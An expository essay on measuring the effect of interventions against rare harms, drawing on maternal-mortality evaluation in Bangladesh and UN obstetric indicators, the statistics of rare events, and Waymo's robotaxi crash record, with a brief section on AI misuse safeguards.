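# Choosing outcome measures for interventions against rare harms

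## The choice between final outcomes and intermediate indicators

An outcome measure is the quantity an evaluator uses to judge whether an intervention worked. For interventions against rare harms, such as deaths in childbirth, serious crashes or terrorist attacks, evaluators can choose between two broad types. A final outcome is the harm itself. An intermediate indicator measures something between the intervention and that harm, such as whether the equipment is in place, whether staff give the right treatment, or how fast an emergency team responds. Much of the thinking on this choice comes from medicine, and maternal health is an unusually clear example.

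A hypothetical rural district with about 2,000 births a year stocks its hospital with blood, trains the staff to treat haemorrhage and pays for a vehicle to fetch women from the villages. Four women die in the year before these changes and two in the year after. The health office must decide whether the programme worked and whether to keep funding it. These numbers are ordinary. UNICEF's *Trends in maternal mortality 2000 to 2023* gives a worldwide figure of 197 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in 2023, or about four per 2,000.

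### Rarity, attribution and partial control

Maternal deaths in the district fell from four to two, but the health office has learned very little about whether the programme reduced the risk. A rate is the number of harms divided by the exposure, which is the number of occasions on which the harm could occur. Here the exposure is about 2,000 births a year. The World Health Organization's *Maternal mortality* (2025) uses a measure of this kind, the maternal mortality ratio, which is the number of maternal deaths per 100,000 live births. The district's ratio fell from 200 to 100, but if the underlying risk had stayed at 2 in 1,000, chance alone would still bring two deaths or fewer in about one year in four. The office could also make the opposite error and drop a programme that was saving lives, because even if the programme had halved the risk, there would be four deaths or more in about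 one year in seven.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A comparison of one year with the next in a single district has hardly any power because a district has far too few births. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's *Lessons Learnt*, a booklet on a decade of evaluating maternal health programmes, concludes that measuring a change in the maternal mortality ratio is not feasible within the usual project life of three to five years. Even hospitals with many deliveries may see fewer than ten deaths.

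Even if the count were larger and the fall clearly more than chance, the office would still face the problem of attribution, which is establishing how much of the change the programme caused. That requires an estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same women in the same years without the programme. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators approximate it with a comparison group, ideally one chosen at random.

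Matlab, a poor rural subdistrict of Bangladesh with unusually good records of births and deaths, shows how much can go wrong in choosing an outcome measure. In 1987 a health project posted trained midwives in some of its villages, backed by a maternity clinic and a system for referring women to hospital. The programme area had about 1,600 pregnancies a year. *Effect on mortality of community-based maternity-care programme in rural Bangladesh* (Fauveau, Stewart and colleagues, 1991) compared it with a neighbouring area without midwives. Death rates from obstetric complications had been similar in both areas for the previous three years. Over the next three, the programme area recorded 1.4 deaths per 1,000 live births and the control area 3.8, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). This suggested that the midwives had reduced deaths, but the programme area's rate represents only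 six or seven deaths over the three years.

Ronsmans, Vanneste and colleagues (1997), in *Decline in maternal mortality in Matlab, Bangladesh*, then examined more areas over a longer period, 1976 to 1993. Obstetric mortality had indeed halved where the midwives first worked (rate ratio 0.50), but over the same years it had also halved in the southern part of a comparison area that had no such programme (0.48). Across the whole period, mortality fell by about 3% a year, with no difference between the area that received intensive health services and the area that did not.

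The midwives may still have had an effect. The confidence intervals are wide, and a later follow-up, *Determinants of reduction in maternal mortality in Matlab, Bangladesh*, found that over thirty years maternal mortality fell by 68% in the project's area and 54% in the area that the government served. But if the government's area is a fair guide to what would have happened without the project, most of the fall would have happened anyway. Random assignment would give a better guide, but it is not always possible. According to the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, a trial that randomises whole communities typically needs at least twelve of them, and when the intervention is a better district hospital, there may not be twelve hospitals to randomise.

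The remaining obstacle is partial control. A hospital can treat only the women who reach it, and whether a woman reaches it is not the hospital's decision. *Maternal mortality in the rural Gambia* describes a model, from the researchers Thaddeus and Maine, that divides the lost time into delay in deciding to seek care, delay in reaching a facility, and delay in receiving adequate treatment there. Muriithi, Ameh and colleagues (2025), in *Variability in the Causes and Delay Factors Contributing to Maternal Mortality*, applied it to national reviews of maternal deaths in Africa. In the 17 countries with figures on delay, late decisions to seek care contributed to an average of 26% of deaths, slow journeys to 15%, and inadequate or late treatment to 61%. (One death can involve more than one delay.)

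Hospitals can therefore influence many of these deaths, but the share varies by country. Failures of treatment contributed to 36% of the reviewed deaths in Sierra Leone and to all of them in Eswatini. The average may also overstate the hospitals' share, since many countries review deaths at health facilities and may miss women who die at home.

Partial control can even make an indicator worsen when an intervention succeeds. A hospital's case fatality rate is the share of women treated there for complications who die. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine points out that a successful campaign in the villages could raise this rate, because more women with complications would come to the hospital. The district's new vehicle might have the same effect.

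### Structure, process and outcome

When the final outcome is this hard to use, it is natural to look earlier in the causal chain, the sequence of steps by which an intervention is supposed to reduce the harm. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) introduced the standard division of that chain in medicine into structure, process and outcome. Structure is what is in place, such as staff, equipment and organisation. In the district, a structure measure might be whether the hospital has blood in stock. Process is what people do, and a process measure could be the share of women with severe haemorrhage who receive a transfusion. Outcome is what happens to the patient, in this case whether she lives.

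Structure is fairly easy to inspect, but using it to judge quality assumes that good facilities lead to good care, and Donabedian thought this link was often not well established. Using process measures assumes that doctors already know what good care is. These measures are narrower than outcomes because they show only whether staff applied that knowledge. He called outcomes "the ultimate validators" of quality, but noted that many things besides care affect them, that some take decades to appear, and that a poor overall result does not show where the fault lies.

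Donabedian also doubted that means and ends separate so neatly. He preferred to think of an unbroken chain in which each intermediate end is a means to the next. System-performance indicators, which measure how a whole protective system works on real or test events, fall between individual actions and the final outcome in this chain. One example is the time from a woman's admission to her treatment, which the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine lists among indicators that international agencies had proposed. The wait grows if the surgeon is away, the blood has run out or nobody alerted the operating theatre, so a single number reflects many separate structures and processes. It also provides more data than mortality does, because it can be measured in every emergency and not only when somebody dies.

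A drill can also test such a system. Donabedian allowed for hypothetical test situations, but he distinguished the capacity to provide care from the care that patients actually get. A team that does well in a rehearsal on a weekday morning has shown its capacity, but not how it performs in the middle of a Sunday night.

Near misses, events that could have ended in the harm but did not, are the intermediate indicators closest to the final outcome. In obstetrics, a near miss is a complication so severe that the woman would probably have died without urgent treatment. Near misses are common enough for statistical analysis where deaths are too rare, provided that hospitals agree on how severe a complication must be to count.

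### What the measurement is for

In *Why Measure Performance?*, Behn (2003) lists eight reasons why public managers measure performance and argues that no single measure serves all eight. In *The 3 Faces of Performance-Measurement*, Solberg and colleagues (1997) draw on work with clinicians in Minnesota to identify three purposes: research, improvement and accountability. For rare harms, these correspond to learning whether an intervention works, running it from week to week, and holding the implementer (the person or organisation that carries it out) to account.

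Learning whether an intervention works requires a defensible counterfactual and enough statistical power, and it can take years. An evaluator who estimates the effect from an intermediate indicator instead of the final outcome is using the indicator as a surrogate. This is a demanding use, because a change in the indicator must then correspond to a change in deaths.

Managers working week by week need almost the opposite kind of measure. As Solberg and colleagues observe, measurement for research is usually too slow, expensive and elaborate to help a single clinic improve. The head of a maternity ward needs a measure that changes quickly and helps her identify what to fix. If the wait for treatment doubles in March, she can look for the cause in April. She can't do this with an annual count of two or four deaths. The wait doesn't have to predict mortality with any precision to be useful to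 her.

Accountability is the most awkward of the three uses of measurement. People outside the hospital care about results, so, according to Solberg and colleagues, they receive data on results, which seldom show how anyone achieved them. Yet it is hardly fair to judge a hospital by deaths that an impassable road caused. Staff also cannot count on keeping the three uses separate. Behn warns that almost any performance measure "can and will be used to evaluate" an agency, whatever the reason for collecting it. For example, a newspaper could use a ward's honest record of its own delays to criticize it.

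### The case for each

Experts in American medicine debated this choice in the 1970s. In 1974 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academy of Sciences, declared that "Quality should be measured by results." One member, Mildred Morehead, dissented in an appendix, arguing that too much emphasis on outcomes would hurt efforts to improve medical practice. McAuliffe (1979) reviewed both sides in *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care*.

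One argument for measuring final outcomes is that they are what matter to the people at risk. A woman in labour cares about the hospital's training record only insofar as it affects whether she and her child survive. A hospital can meet every process target without saving anyone if the targets reward the wrong actions or the right actions done badly. Supporters of outcome measurement added that it avoids disputes about whose procedure is best. *Evaluating policy and service interventions* (Lilford, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) contains what seems to be the strongest argument. A broad reform affects hundreds of clinical processes and makes some of them worse, and a patient outcome captures the net effect, including damage that nobody thought to measure.

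McAuliffe replied that good care sometimes fails and that patients often recover despite bad care. Clinical researchers randomise patients because raw outcomes mislead, and a hospital audit without controls can mislead in the same way. One of the studies he cites found higher crude death rates in teaching and accredited hospitals than in others, most likely because their patients were sicker. In another, researchers at Stanford adjusted deaths and complications after surgery for differences between patients, and all the hospital and surgeon characteristics they had measured then explained at most 1% of the variation. McAuliffe took this as evidence against outcome measures. It could equally count against structure measures, since the characteristics were things like hospital size and surgeons' certificates.

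A stronger argument for measuring process is arithmetical. Lilford and colleagues note that a change in outcomes can never be larger than the change in clinical errors that caused it, and is usually much smaller. An inexpensive reform may therefore be well worth its cost even if its effect on deaths is too small to detect. They warn against the common mistake of treating "no evidence of effect" as evidence that there was none.

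Much of the disagreement is about how reliably a given action produces the result. Tetanus vaccine protects reliably, whoever gives or receives it, so the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine accepts a count of women vaccinated in place of a count of tetanus deaths. Evaluators can also count antenatal visits, but they do not know how much protection a visit gives. The district's programme falls somewhere between these two cases. Transfusion clearly saves women who are bleeding to death, but a package of blood, training and transport can fail at many points.

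For packages of this kind, *Measuring Progress in Safe Motherhood Programmes* (1999) recommends using many process indicators, enough to build a convincing case that the programme caused the change. In *Why did maternal mortality decline in Matlab?*, Maine and colleagues (1996) had used data on intermediate events in this way. They concluded that the midwives had probably succeeded together with the physicians at the clinic, and that the ability to refer women onward was important. This plausibly explains how the programme could have saved lives. But a year later Ronsmans and colleagues reported a similar fall in an area without the programme, which casts doubt on whether the programme caused the decline, and more detail about the midwives' work cannot resolve that doubt.

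The fall from four deaths to two does not justify either cancelling the programme or celebrating it. The health office would do better to check whether more women with complications now arrive for treatment, whether they wait less for it, and what happened in neighbouring districts over the same two years.

### Measures against AI misuse

Companies that develop AI systems face the same obstacles when they try to prevent misuse. A safeguard is a measure a developer takes to prevent misuse of its system or harm from it, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. The final outcome might be a successful attack with a pathogen. These attacks are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that the safeguard works. To attribute an attack to the system, an investigator must estimate uplift, which is how much access to the system increases a person's ability to do harm. That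 requires judging what the attacker could have done without the system. The developer also has only partial control over the outcome, which depends on the attacker's skill and materials, the police, and what other companies' models will answer.

Partial control is worse here than in the maternity ward because people can adapt to an intervention, unlike a haemorrhage treated with a transfusion. Skivington, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions*, observe that interventions can provoke responses from other agents, and give the example of shops that responded to a ban on multi-buy alcohol discounts by cutting the price of single items. Similarly, someone whose request a model has refused can rephrase it or try another model.

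## How many events a final outcome requires

Evaluators can use basic probability theory to calculate how many events they need before trusting a change in a final outcome, such as the district's fall from four maternal deaths to two.

### Counting rare events

Statisticians usually describe counts of rare events with the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events occur independently and at a constant rate. If the expected number of events is μ, the probability of seeing exactly k is e^(−μ) μ^k / k!. The standard deviation is √μ, so the typical error, as a share of the expected count, is 1/√μ.

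That expression depends only on the number of events, not on the number of people observed. Four deaths among 2,000 births and four among two million births imply very different rates, but the relative error is 50% in both cases. Observing more people reduces the error only because it yields more events. An evaluator who wants an error of 10% needs to record about 100 deaths, which would take 25 years in a district that loses four women a year. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice the typical error in each direction, though for very small counts it extends further above the estimate than below it. Four deaths in 2,000 births are consistent with any underlying ratio from about 55 to 510 per 100,000.

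When no events occur, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the true rate. If that rate is r and the exposure is n, the probability of seeing no events is e^(−rn). Setting this to 0.05 and solving for r gives −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. A higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. If the district had a year with no maternal deaths, the upper limit would be 3/2,000, or 150 per 100,000, which is not far below the world average of 197.

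Both formulas are too optimistic when events come in clusters, as they can when thousands of cars run the same software. In April 2026, the robotaxis of Apollo Go, a Chinese service, stopped across Wuhan, apparently at once. Several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). Because such crashes have a common cause, they carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) makes the related point that an assessor needs more additional testing after consecutive failures than after isolated ones.

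### Test-driving a car to prove it safe

Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no deadlier, its developer would need −ln(0.05)/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles without a death, or about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. By 2016, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

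That is the easiest case, since it assumes a perfect record. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the developer would have to observe (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate this means 8.8 billion miles. Showing a modest improvement is harder still. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the car's true rate, the distance required is

n = λ₁ × ((z₁ + z₂)/(λ₀ − λ₁))²

where z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. For a car that is 20% safer than human drivers, n is about 11 billion miles. The gap between the two rates enters as a square, so small improvements are extremely expensive to prove, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

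Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods such as simulation. In December 2025 the software engineering researcher Derek Jones objected on a mailing list that the fleet of 100 cars was arbitrary. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a developer could prove a car safe before its mass release. A fleet of 100,000 can help answer only a different question, whether a car already in mass use has turned out to be safe.

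### Waymo's crash record

By 2026 there was enough driving to start answering the later question. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. In June, Waymo (2026) reported on more than 220 million miles driven without a human driver through the end of March 2026. Its cars had 47 fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries than expected, a reduction of 94%. That implies 50 expected crashes (47/0.94) and 3 actual ones.

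A later update to Waymo's data hub covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026. It gives a 94.8% reduction and 55 fewer crashes, which implies 58 expected and 3 observed, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Waymo's figures through December 2025 also showed 3 observed crashes, when about 38 were expected.

A rate based on three events is very imprecise. The exact 95% Poisson interval around a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 15% of the human one. Even 15% would be an 85% reduction. Kalra and Paddock's billions of miles were needed to detect a small difference, and this difference is much larger. The billions of miles that human drivers covered in the same cities barely narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo having only three crashes.

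Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough to expect a statistically significant result, and a rough calculation supports this. At Kalra and Paddock's national rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides a benchmark closer to Waymo's streets. On roads other than freeways in the metropolitan areas where Waymo operated, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes.

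Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. One was a multi-car wreck in San Francisco, which NBC Bay Area described as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In the other, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo and was thrown into the path of another car. If six were expected, chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in 16; if three were expected, about two times in five. The record suggests fewer deaths but does not establish it. Waymo has now driven almost exactly 275 million miles, but Kalra and Paddock asked for that distance without a death.

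### The severity ladder

Less severe outcomes accumulate much faster than deaths, so showing an improvement in them takes less driving. In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, showing a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles for deaths, but only 161 million for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. The table lists outcomes by severity for Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The counts are recovered from the published reductions, and the intervals are calculated as if the human benchmark were exact.

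| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| An airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Death | about 3 to 6 | at least 2 | not established |

Waymo defines the third rung as serious injury "or worse" because, if it counted serious injuries alone, a change that turned some of them into deaths would look like an improvement.

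A common outcome is informative about a rarer, more severe one if the intervention does not change the share of crashes that reach the greater severity. Waymo's cars have changed that share. Applying the 82% reduction in injury crashes to the 58 expected serious ones predicts about ten, but there were three. This is probably because the cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 169 and 88. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crashes for several operators with a national sample of human ones. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers'. A typical injury crash involving a Waymo therefore differs from a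 typical human one, and is probably milder.

The error here was on the cautious side, but extrapolating from serious crashes to deaths could err the other way. On the benchmarks above, about one in ten serious crashes of human-driven cars is fatal. If the two known fatal crashes are among Waymo's three serious ones, its share is two in three. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they are a reason not to assume that deaths have also fallen by 95%.

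An intervention can also cause the rare harm in a new way that doesn't show up in counts of less severe events. In 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The robotaxi braked, stopped on top of her, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. A count of minor collisions would not have predicted this. Such counts are especially uninformative because they consist largely of scratches. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reports to federal regulators, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour.

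### Crashes that other drivers cause

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and either hurt somebody or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those, the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or a red light. Only one of the 78 involved a moving Waymo hitting somebody where the car could plausibly bear some responsibility. It struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

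The count therefore depends partly on how other drivers behave. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, with a confidence interval that just includes no difference. Even a flawless car would sometimes get hit at a red light, so the count can't fall to zero while people drive the other cars. Including these collisions understates how well Waymo's system drives.

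There are still good reasons to include crashes in which the Waymo was not at fault. The human benchmark also counts drivers who were not at fault, so removing these crashes from Waymo's side alone would bias the comparison in its favor. Waymo points out that fault is a legal question, and it would be awkward for the company to decide it in its own cases. A car can also provoke other people's mistakes. In one of the rear-end crashes, the Waymo had stopped because it detected an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

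Even this rule misses some consequences. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not equipped to drive on, and it stopped in the right lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The Waymo's stop set off the crash, but nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo's comparison excludes the crash because it leaves out freeways and counts only crashes in which something touched its car, to match police databases, which do not list untouched vehicles.

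### Objections to the comparison

Some critics object that the benchmark, average human driving, includes drunk and distracted drivers and cars without modern safety features. Waymo answers that its cars drive in this same traffic, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo's cars have, however, been compared directly with modern human-driven ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for the latest generation of them.

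Geography makes a bigger difference. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles. Waymo weights the human data towards the streets where its cars drive most and assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, didn't correct for underreporting, and got 1.27. To keep the comparison fair, they instead removed Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. Across all cities they found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's 82%. But in San Francisco they found only a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes of every severity, so the local results depend heavily on the method.

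Analysts cited by Quartz also object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Both comparisons exclude freeway driving by humans too, but the remaining roads still differ. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo also concedes that it cannot adjust for time of day and that its cities get little snow. Its results apply to the streets where its cars drive, and are weak evidence of how safe they would be on a rural highway in winter.

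Injury counts are also harder to compare because robotaxis often drive with nobody inside to be hurt. In Jang's data, somebody was hurt in 66% of crashes by human drivers and 28% of driverless crashes, but in 44% of driverless crashes where the car had an occupant. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo's best reply is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployment fell by 82% as well.

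The last objection is that the company supplies the data. Federal regulators require the crash reports, and Waymo publishes its mileage and its list of crashes so that others can repeat the analysis. Teoh and colleagues read the reports independently and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes (interval 60% to 75%), but they still had to rely on Waymo's mileage and on narratives that the operators write. The wording of these narratives matters. When Jang had a language model read them, it identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the coded points of contact indicated that it was.

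The count of serious crashes can also be too low, because Waymo includes a crash only when a police report confirms the injury and lists it as "unknown" until it obtains the report. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a Waymo at a red light in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to Waymo's report to the regulator, which appears in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo's count for Phoenix is one, which is probably the motorcyclist's death in nearby Tempe, so the Scottsdale crash may still be listed as unknown. With so few events, each such case changes the estimate, but three more would still leave a reduction of 90%.

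### Adding road miles to earlier evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that nothing is known about a car except how far it has driven. Strigini considers this unrealistic, since any company developing a car would take precautions that give some confidence in its safety before it reaches the road. In Bayesian inference, the assessor expresses that confidence as a prior, the probability that the car is safe enough given the earlier evidence, and updates it as the miles accumulate.

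Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, recalculated the 275 million mile figure in this way. Suppose engineers aim to make a car 100 times safer than human drivers and are 90% confident, before road testing, that they have succeeded. The method deliberately assumes the worst about the 10% chance that the car has missed this target: that it is just slightly more dangerous than a human driver, which makes the failure as hard as possible to detect.

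The odds that the car is safe enough therefore start at 9 to 1. To reach 95% confidence, they must rise to 19 to 1, a factor of only 2.1. Each mile without a death raises the odds a little, because a safe car is slightly more likely than a less safe one to drive a mile without a death, and 69 million such miles are enough. If the engineers begin with only 10% confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and must rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles, well over Kalra and Paddock's figure.

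The same driving record can thus be ample or inadequate depending on what the assessor believed beforehand, and that prior belief needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations, the track record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and tests of simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. They warn against choosing a prior because it is mathematically convenient, since data with few or no failures are too sparse to correct a bad assumption. Strigini recalls that he and Bev Littlewood made a similar argument in 1993, that the limited flying before an airliner's certification added almost nothing to engineers' existing confidence in a claim of less than one accident in a billion flying hours.

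After a death, the conservative Bayesian method can also require far more miles than the classical one. In an example with one death and a stricter safety target, it requires 3.9 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, compared with 243 million for the classical calculation.

Software updates make it harder to accumulate enough miles. Waymo pools miles across software releases, because splitting them up would reduce statistical power, and it relies on a separate safety review to approve each new release. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a new version needs, depending on how sure engineers are that it is no worse than the old one. If they are certain, the 69 million miles already driven count in full. If they are 99% sure, the new version must drive another 19 million miles without a death. If they are 80% sure, it must drive 170 million, more than twice what the first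 version needed, because engineers can't tell from miles driven on the old software whether the update made the car worse.

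## Where along the causal chain to measure

At the World Summit for Children in 1990, governments promised to halve maternal mortality by 2000, and each country was supposed to report its progress. Most poor countries could not measure theirs by counting deaths, as Maine, Wardlaw and colleagues (1997) explained in *Guidelines for Monitoring the Availability and Use of Obstetric Services*, issued jointly by UNICEF, WHO and the UN Population Fund. A country without reliable death registration would have to survey about 200,000 households to estimate a ratio of 400 deaths per 100,000 births to within 20%, and 800,000 to estimate it to within 10%.

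A survey of 32,215 households in Addis Ababa, published in 1985, found 45 maternal deaths, a ratio of 566 per 100,000 live births (95% interval 374 to 758). If mortality had then halved, a repeat survey would have had an interval from 175 to 391, which overlaps the first. Maine and colleagues concluded that such a survey could not detect even a halving. This is slightly too pessimistic, because two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, and a standard test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.01. But a repeat survey would probably have missed a fall of a quarter.

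A cheaper technique, the sisterhood method, asks adults whether any of their sisters died in pregnancy or childbirth. It needs far fewer households, but in its original form it estimates mortality about 12 years before the survey, so it can't measure a current programme's effect. Official records can also be unreliable. They missed 22% of maternal deaths in England and Wales in 1982–84 and more than half in São Paulo in 1986, partly because doctors often recorded the bleeding or infection but not the pregnancy.

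*Using the UN Process Indicators of Emergency Obstetric Services* (Paxton, Maine and Hijab, 2003) mentions a recommendation to hold mortality surveys only once every ten years, whereas managers need results within months.

### Drawing the pathway

*A Strategy for the Evaluation of Activities To Reduce Maternal Mortality* (Ward, Maine and colleagues, 1994) proposed using selected process indicators instead. The district's health office could apply the paper's four-stage strategy to its new vehicle.

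The office would start by drawing the pathway through which the vehicle is supposed to prevent deaths. A family recognises that a woman is bleeding dangerously and calls for help, the driver brings her to the hospital, the staff give her blood in time, and she survives. The office would then mark what outside events could affect each step, such as floods that close the road or a private clinic that opens nearby. Next it would set an indicator for each step: the number of calls, the number of women with complications who arrive, how long they wait for treatment, and the number who die. Measuring everything would cost too much, so the office would finally select a combination of indicators that it can afford and that covers the steps most likely to fail.

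Combining measures from several steps helps to locate a fault. If calls double but arrivals do not, the problem is probably the vehicle or the road. If arrivals double and the wait gets longer, the hospital may not have enough staff for the extra patients. Marking external influences in advance also makes it harder to credit the programme with changes it did not cause. If the government paves the main road in the same year, the office knows to ask women how they travelled. The office still lacks a counterfactual, though, and, as in Matlab, good data on the pathway cannot replace one.

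### The six UN indicators

Maine and colleagues turned this approach into a standard set of six indicators, so that countries could compare their results. The table gives the levels they considered acceptable in 1997 and the levels in WHO's *Monitoring emergency obstetric care* (2009), which revised the guidelines.

| Indicator | Acceptable level, 1997 | Acceptable level, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities providing emergency obstetric care | Per 500,000 people, at least 1 comprehensive and 4 basic | Per 500,000 people, at least 5, including at least 1 comprehensive |
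| Geographical distribution | Every subnational area meets the same minimum | Every subnational area meets the new minimum |
| Share of all births that take place in these facilities | At least 15% | Countries set their own |
| Met need: share of women with complications treated in these facilities | 100% of the estimated number | 100% of the estimated number |
| Caesarean sections as a share of all births | 5% to 15% | 5% to 15% |
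| Deaths among women treated for complications (case fatality rate) | Below 1% | Below 1%, for direct obstetric complications |

Most of these levels are based on estimates that at least 15% of pregnant women develop serious complications and at least 5% need a caesarean. A population of half a million with a high birth rate has about 20,000 births a year, so about 3,000 women would be expected to have complications, and 1,000 of them would need surgery. A single large hospital could in theory treat all of these women, but many could not reach it in time, so the guidelines also recommend smaller facilities.

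Maine and colleagues classify a facility by what its staff do. A basic facility performs six "signal functions": giving three kinds of drugs by injection or drip (antibiotics, anticonvulsants and drugs that contract the uterus), removing the placenta by hand, removing other retained tissue, and assisting vaginal delivery with forceps or a vacuum device. A comprehensive facility also performs caesareans and blood transfusions. Official status and actual practice can differ widely. In a 1993 survey of 20 district hospitals in Bangladesh, all supposed to be comprehensive, six were working only at the basic level. Of 25 smaller health complexes, ten fell short of even the basic level, although each employed a full-time doctor.

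The distribution indicator exists because women with complications need treatment quickly. Without it, a haemorrhage after birth kills in about two hours on average, and most other complications kill in between half a day and six days. Travel times would be a better measure of access, but collecting them for a whole country is slow and expensive, so the guidelines apply the national minimum for facilities to smaller areas instead. In Syria in 1982, facilities clustered in Damascus and the provincial capitals, and the province of El-Hassakeh had one basic facility when it needed at least five or six.

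The next three indicators concern use. If fewer than 15% of births take place in facilities that can handle emergencies, some women with complications are certainly going without treatment. A share of 15% or more doesn't show that they are all being treated, because the beds might be full of women having normal deliveries. Met need avoids this problem by counting only women with complications, but many hospitals don't record complications well. They usually keep a log of the operating theatre, so caesareans can serve as a rough substitute. Surgeons can perform too many caesareans as well as too few, so this is the only indicator with both a minimum and a maximum. In Brazilian hospitals, the rate was 32% in the mid-1980s. A national average can hide both problems. A country at 8% might have a rate of 50% in its cities and almost none in its villages.

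Managers should go through the list in order and intervene at the first indicator that falls short. If a country has enough facilities in the right places but women do not use them, building another hospital will not help much.

The case fatality rate is an outcome measure, although it is called a "process indicator", and it too depends on a small number of deaths. In the district, 2,000 births should produce about 300 complications. If all these women reached the hospital, four deaths would be a rate of 1.3% and two deaths a rate of 0.7%. A fall from four deaths to two, which chance could easily explain, would move the hospital from failing the standard to meeting it.

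Met need has a different weakness, since its denominator assumes that 15% of births involve complications. If the true share were 20%, a district that treated 300 women a year would be meeting 75% of the need, not 100%. Maine and colleagues already knew of early research suggesting that the share might be above 15%. *A common monitoring framework for ending preventable maternal mortality, 2015–2030* (Moran, Jolivet and colleagues, 2016) left met need out of its core indicators because nobody had validated the 15%.

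WHO's handbook added two indicators: deaths of babies during labour or very soon after birth, and the share of maternal deaths due to indirect causes such as malaria and HIV. It also added newborn resuscitation to the signal functions. WHO considered such indicators more practical than death rates for running a programme, but warned that they cannot replace the maternal mortality ratio as a measure of how many women die.

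The signal functions also have a small-number problem. A facility counts as functioning only if its staff have performed each one in the past three months. Suppose one birth in 100 needs forceps or a vacuum device, and a health centre handles 200 births a year. Its staff would then have no such case in about 60% of three-month periods. Paxton and colleagues accept that a centre with so few patients does not qualify. This is somewhat reasonable, since people lose skills they rarely use, but such a centre can fail because it has too few patients, even if its staff are competent.

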